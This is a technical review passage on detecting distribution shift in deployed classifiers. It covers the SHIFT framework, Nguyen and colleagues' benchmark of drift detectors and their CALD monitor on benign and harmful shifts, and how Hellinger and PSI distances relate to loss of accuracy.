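Even with labels for every patient, average accuracy can hide a large drop in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed a framework called SHIFT to find such groups. The user sets the smallest group size and the smallest drop in accuracy that matter, such as 5 percent of patients and 5 percentage points. SHIFT searches part of the labelled data for a group that meets both thresholds, then tests that group's drop in accuracy on the rest. Without this split, SHIFT would often report a group that did badly only by chance.

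SHIFT tests separately for losses due to covariate shift and losses due to concept shift. If either test finds an affected group, SHIFT then tests whether changes in one or a few features can explain the loss.

In simulations, Singh, Xia and colleagues changed the data for only part of the population. SHIFT detected 94 percent of the covariate shifts and 56 percent of the concept shifts, compared with 46 and 6 percent for MMD. They also applied a model that predicts public health insurance coverage in Nebraska to people in Louisiana. Its accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, and by 19.4 points in a group that made up half of the Louisiana data. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUC from 0.69 to 0.73. Updating it only for the affected group, and only for the demographic features that SHIFT had identified, raised AUC to 0.75, although the uncertainty ranges of the two AUCs overlap.

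Their hospital example is a model that predicts unplanned readmissions. They trained it on 7,468 records from an academic hospital and applied it to 6,515 from a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients who cannot pay. Average accuracy fell by 6.1 points, but it fell by 15.4 points in a group containing 41.8 percent of the new patients. If that group was about as common at the academic hospital, average accuracy for the other patients did not fall.

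Singh, Xia and colleagues used SHIFT to trace the loss to one feature, the number of emergency department visits, and found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently from their records. After they corrected this, the test no longer found a group with a significant loss from covariate shift. A Hellinger distance for each feature might have flagged the same fault without labels, but it could not have shown which patients the fault affected or how much the model's accuracy had fallen for them.

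## Fourteen shifts, half of them classed as benign

Most tests of the hospital monitors used only harmful shifts. In a comparison published in November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues also counted alarms on shifts that did little or no damage. They ran fifteen existing detectors and their own new one on fourteen shifts, seven of which they classed as benign.

The study used two classifiers, TabPFN and TabICL. Both are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables. A user gives the model a table of labelled cases and some unlabelled ones, and it predicts the missing labels in one pass without further training. For example, a lender could supply 1,000 past applicants with known outcomes and get predictions for this week's applicants.

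### How the study sorted the shifts

Seven of the datasets are tables, and the other seven contain images or texts, which a separate network converted into 512 to 1,024 numbers per item. For each dataset, the model received 1,024 labelled cases from one group, such as men in US census data, and then classified cases from another, such as women. Only Bank Marketing compares two periods of the same operation, using a Portuguese bank's sales calls from before and after the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008.

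Nguyen and colleagues computed each detector's score on 50 batches of 128 unshifted cases and set its threshold so that about 5 percent of those batches would raise an alarm. They then counted the alarms on 50 batches of shifted cases, and repeated the procedure ten times with different samples.

They measured TabPFN's accuracy on 1,280 cases from each group, and called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than √(ln(1/0.05)/1,280), or about 4.8 percentage points. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far averages are likely to vary by chance. If nothing had changed, a drop that large would occur in at most 5 percent of samples.

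The line therefore separates drops that chance could explain from those it could not, regardless of whether an operator could accept them. With 10,000 cases per group, the same formula would put the line at 1.7 points, and four of the seven benign shifts would count as harmful if their measured losses stayed the same. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the shift counted as benign even though the error rate nearly doubled, from 4.8 to 9.2 percent. Adult Income and Diabetes Readmission are the clearest tests of false alarms because accuracy rose in both.

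### Alarms from distances

The table shows how often three distance-based detectors raised an alarm. MMD compares the whole batch with the labelled cases. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far each new case lies from the five most similar labelled cases, using the model's internal representation. The third applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each number in that representation and corrects for multiple testing.

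| Dataset | Change between old and new data | Change in accuracy (points) | MMD | Nearest neighbours | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | men to women | +9.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes Readmission | emergency to planned admissions | +2.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon | other reviewers | −1.5 | 34% | 22% | 24% |
| Credit Default | university to graduate school | −2.8 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
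| Folktables | one US state to another | −3.1 | 100% | 77% | 34% |
| Bank Marketing | before to after Lehman's collapse | −4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | reversed pairing of hair colour and sex | −4.5 | 46% | 100% | 51% |
| CivilComments | comments that mention social groups | −7.4 | 91% | 100% | 58% |
| Camelyon17 | another hospital | −8.9 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Waterbirds | birds on unusual backgrounds | −11.6 | 100% | 97% | 99% |
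| CIFAR-10.1 | newly collected photographs | −12.4 | 68% | 10% | 72% |
| UCI Heart | another hospital | −15.6 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| PACS | photographs to paintings and drawings | −27.9 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Covertype | forests at higher altitude | −83.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MMD raised an alarm in 68 to 100 percent of trials on the harmful shifts, but also in every trial on five of the seven benign ones. The nearest-neighbour detector raised an alarm in an average of 86 percent of trials on harmful and benign shifts alike, so its alarms didn't indicate whether a shift was harmful. It raised an alarm in only 10 percent of trials on CIFAR-10.1, where accuracy fell by 12.4 points, and in every trial on the two shifts that raised accuracy.

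On Adult Income, twelve of the fifteen existing detectors raised an alarm every time, because work, hours and other features had changed so much. But TabPFN's accuracy rose from 82.0 to 91.4 percent. High incomes were rarer among the women in these 1994 census records, which made "low income" a safer prediction.

These rates show how often a distance exceeded what chance would produce, not how large it was. A higher MMD threshold might have flagged fewer benign shifts, but the paper did not test one. It also does not give the distances themselves, so readers cannot check whether they were larger on the harmful shifts. *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, a January 2026 paper on data from radio networks, describes the analysis that would answer this, which is to measure how well a distance correlates with model performance over many pairs of datasets.

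### How far the result reaches the Hellinger distance

The Hellinger distance was not among the fifteen detectors. One of them is called H-divergence, but the H does not stand for Hellinger. H-divergence is a classifier that learns to tell old cases from new ones, and its score is its accuracy. Its alarm rate averaged 91 percent on the benign shifts and 89 percent on the harmful ones.

The two measures are still related, because any shift that this detector can reliably detect has a positive joint Hellinger distance. If such a classifier is right 75 percent of the time on equal numbers of old and new cases, the total variation distance must be at least 0.5 and the joint Hellinger distance at least 0.37. Monitoring software, however, usually compares one feature at a time. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector in the table comes closest to that, although it compares the model's internal numbers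 instead of the original features.

We can work out part of the Hellinger result for two of the datasets without an experiment. Nguyen and colleagues split Credit Default by education and Covertype by altitude, and list both among the features. If these columns stayed in the tables, no value of education or altitude occurs in both the old and the new data, so the Hellinger distance for each of these two features is 1.

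The alarm threshold would be far lower. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) derives thresholds for the PSI from a chi-square distribution, as Karasan and Hekimoğlu did for Jensen–Shannon divergence. With ten bins, 128 new cases and 1,024 old ones, a 5 percent false-alarm rate gives a PSI threshold of 0.15, which corresponds to a Hellinger distance of about 0.14. Correcting for Covertype's 54 features raises that distance to about 0.18.

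A monitor that tracked the largest single-feature distance would therefore raise an alarm on every batch from both datasets, even though one shift lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and the other by 83.5. An average over all features might separate the two shifts, but that depends on how much the other features changed.

The seven image and text datasets have hundreds of features, too many for a joint histogram. The survey *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) advises reducing the number of dimensions before computing a Hellinger distance on such data. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) cites an earlier comparison that recommended the distance only for data with one or a few features.

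### Detectors that read the model's outputs

The table compares detectors that use the model's outputs, such as its confidence, with detectors that use distances. It also includes CALD, the study's own monitor. The figures are unweighted averages over the seven benign and seven harmful shifts. The last row comes from a separate experiment with TabPFN.

| Detector | Alarms on benign shifts | Alarms on harmful shifts |
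|---|---|---|
| MMD | 83% | 94% |
| Nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, internal numbers | 63% | 90% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, predicted probabilities | 53% | 88% |
| Confidence | 55% | 95% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 53% | 77% |
| CALD on TabICL | 43% | 95% |
| Drop in confidence only | 24% | 97% |

Confidence detected the harmful shifts as often as MMD did and raised far fewer alarms on the benign ones. But each average covers only seven shifts, so one dataset can move it by up to 14 points.

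The two confidence rows probably differ because of the direction of the test. Nguyen and colleagues oriented the existing detectors' scores so that their AUC (the chance that a shifted batch gets a higher drift score than an unshifted one) lay between 0.5 and 1. If they did this separately for each dataset, a rise in confidence counted as an alarm on any dataset where the shift made the model more confident. That would explain why confidence raised an alarm in every trial on Adult Income, while the version that responds only to a drop raised none.

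If a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its average confidence roughly matches its accuracy, so a fall in average confidence from 90 to 80 percent suggests a ten-point loss of accuracy. The plankton classifiers' daily confidence had followed their accuracy. In the X-ray study by Badea and colleagues, the change in average predicted probability was the best predictor of one measure of harm.

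This link fails when the model is overconfident or when a benign shift makes it uncertain. On Bank Marketing, confidence fell sharply although accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, and the confidence-drop monitor raised an alarm every time. The paper does not report how this monitor's threshold was set, so the 24 and 97 percent figures may be optimistic.

### CALD

Nguyen and colleagues present CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement) as their main result. Like the hospital disagreement monitors, it tries to make a model change its predictions on new cases. It keeps 128 labelled cases, the anchor, from the original data. For each new batch, it briefly retrains the model's last layers to predict the anchor's labels correctly while changing the original predictions on the batch. After 50 steps it records the anchor loss, which measures how badly the retrained model predicts the anchor's labels.

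If the batch resembles the anchor, the two aims conflict and the loss stays high. If it does not, the model can contradict itself on the new cases without getting worse on the anchor, and the loss falls. One training step changes the anchor loss by about

−η(‖gₐ‖² + gₐ·gₑ)

where η is the step size, gₐ is the gradient of the anchor loss and gₑ is the gradient of the loss that rewards contradiction. The product gₐ·gₑ is usually more negative for familiar batches, which slows the fall. CALD raises an alarm when the final loss is lower than about 95 percent of the losses it recorded for unshifted batches.

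With TabICL, CALD raised an alarm in at least 99 percent of trials on six of the seven harmful shifts and in 71 percent on UCI Heart. With TabPFN, it did so in only 19 percent on Camelyon17 and 46 percent on Waterbirds. With both models, it failed on two benign shifts, raising false alarms in at least 98 percent of trials on Bank Marketing and at least 92 percent on Diabetes Readmission, where accuracy had risen.

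The size of its signal did not match the loss of accuracy either. With TabPFN, the anchor loss fell by 0.35 more on shifted than on unshifted batches of Diabetes Readmission. On Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points, the difference was 0.07.

CALD's best-known success is that it raised no alarm on Adult Income. The anchor loss separated men from women perfectly there, with an AUC of 1.00, but it rose, and CALD raises an alarm only when the loss falls. The loss also rose in two of CALD's other successes, CelebA with TabICL and Folktables with TabPFN. The rise may reflect that these shifts are harmless, since a model that is more confident about new cases is harder to push into contradicting itself. But CALD's advantage over plain confidence depends on Adult Income. Without that dataset, the average alarm rate on the benign shifts is 50 percent for CALD on TabICL and 48 percent for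 confidence.

The main results also use information that an operator would not have, namely which batches are shifted. Of three step sizes, Nguyen and colleagues chose the largest for which the difference between unshifted and shifted batches had stopped changing direction, and they did this for each dataset and model. The paper acknowledges that CALD's guarantee of at most about 7 percent false alarms when nothing has changed does not cover this procedure.

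A fixed step size solves that problem, and its false-alarm rate averaged 6.4 to 6.8 percent in tests without a shift. It hardly changed TabPFN's average results on the fourteen shifts, but individual results changed drastically. The alarm rate rose from 19 to 100 percent on Camelyon17 and from 46 to 100 percent on Waterbirds. It fell from 100 to 37 percent on PACS, where the model had lost 27.9 points of accuracy.

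To reduce alarms on benign shifts, Nguyen and colleagues tried counting a CALD alarm only when confidence also dropped. With the fixed step size, this lowered TabPFN's alarm rate on those shifts from 50 to 17 percent. But the combination caught only 74 percent of the harmful shifts, while the drop in confidence alone caught 97 percent. CALD was also slower, taking 8.4 seconds per batch with TabPFN on a fast graphics processor, compared with at most 0.67 seconds for any existing detector.

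### Moving the data along the boundary

In an artificial dataset with two features, Nguyen and colleagues could vary harm and distance separately. Rotating the boundary between the classes made the model's predictions wrong, while sliding the data along the boundary left every point on the correct side. The researchers matched how far the two changes moved the data, so a feature distance would not show which was worse.

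CALD's AUC rose from 0.5, no better than chance, to 1.0 as the rotation and the loss of accuracy grew. The AUC stayed near chance when the data slid by 0.7 standard deviations, but CALD raised alarms after slides of 2.1 and 7.1. CALD therefore avoided false alarms only when the benign shift was small.

When a bell-shaped feature slides by d standard deviations, the Hellinger distance is √(1 − e^(−d²/8)). The three slides give distances of 0.24, 0.65 and almost 1. At the study's usual batch size, the alarm threshold for one feature would be about 0.14, so a Hellinger monitor would probably have raised an alarm on all three.

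A similar test on Waterbirds raised the share of birds on unusual backgrounds, and CALD's AUC again rose as accuracy fell. This test has the same weakness as Piano and colleagues' tests with altered images, because the share of changed cases determined both the AUC and the loss of accuracy.

Two further tests used ten datasets, one changing only the labels and the other only the class proportions. Changing the labels lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points, but CALD, like any label-free monitor, did not detect the change. Its AUC stayed within 0.03 of its unshifted value on nine datasets. Accuracy barely moved when the class proportions changed, but CALD's AUC reached 0.92 or more on seven datasets.

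### Other comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few other recent comparisons report both a histogram distance and a loss of accuracy. *CredWise* (2026), which describes a credit-risk assessment system, compared loans from 2007–2016 with later ones. The PSI for borrowers' use of their revolving credit was 0.10 in 2017 and 0.33 in 2018, equivalent to Hellinger distances of about 0.11 and 0.20. The 2018 PSI exceeds 0.25, the usual threshold for a substantial change. Ten of the twelve listed features stayed below 0.10. *CredWise* says that this drift does not by itself establish that the model got worse, and examines performance separately.

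In Singh's test with shifted ages, the PSI raised an alarm on 40 to 84 percent of the shifted days, depending on the size of the shift, but Singh did not measure how the shifts affected a classifier's accuracy.

Studies that correlate a distance with performance have found moderate relationships, though none used the Hellinger distance. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) compared datasets using several distances related to the Wasserstein distance. The correlation between these distances and the accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier was generally about −0.5, and about −0.35 for one of the faster approximations. At −0.5, the distance accounts for a quarter of the variation in accuracy. These distances compare the datasets class by class, which requires labels.

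*MIST* (2025) found a closer relationship, with a rank correlation of about 0.68 between squared error and distance in the model's internal representation. But this model estimates how much information two variables share, so the result may not carry over to classifiers.

*Anticipating the Optimism Gap* (2026) weakened the signals that radio-fault detectors rely on, in steps of known severity. Across 52 combinations of detector and fault, the rank correlation between severity and lost AUC averaged 0.50 and was positive in 42. The paper calls the trend unsurprising, since weakening a signal that a detector needs must lower its performance. It compared lost AUC with the imposed severity rather than with a distance measured from the data, so an operator could not reproduce the comparison on an unknown shift.

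Giving more weight to the features that matter to the model can make a feature distance track accuracy more closely. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) multiplies each feature's Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Wasserstein result by the model's importance score for that feature, so a change in an unused feature adds little to the total. But the weights do not show whether an important feature has shifted towards values where the model makes more mistakes or fewer, so a shift like the one in Adult Income could still produce a high score.
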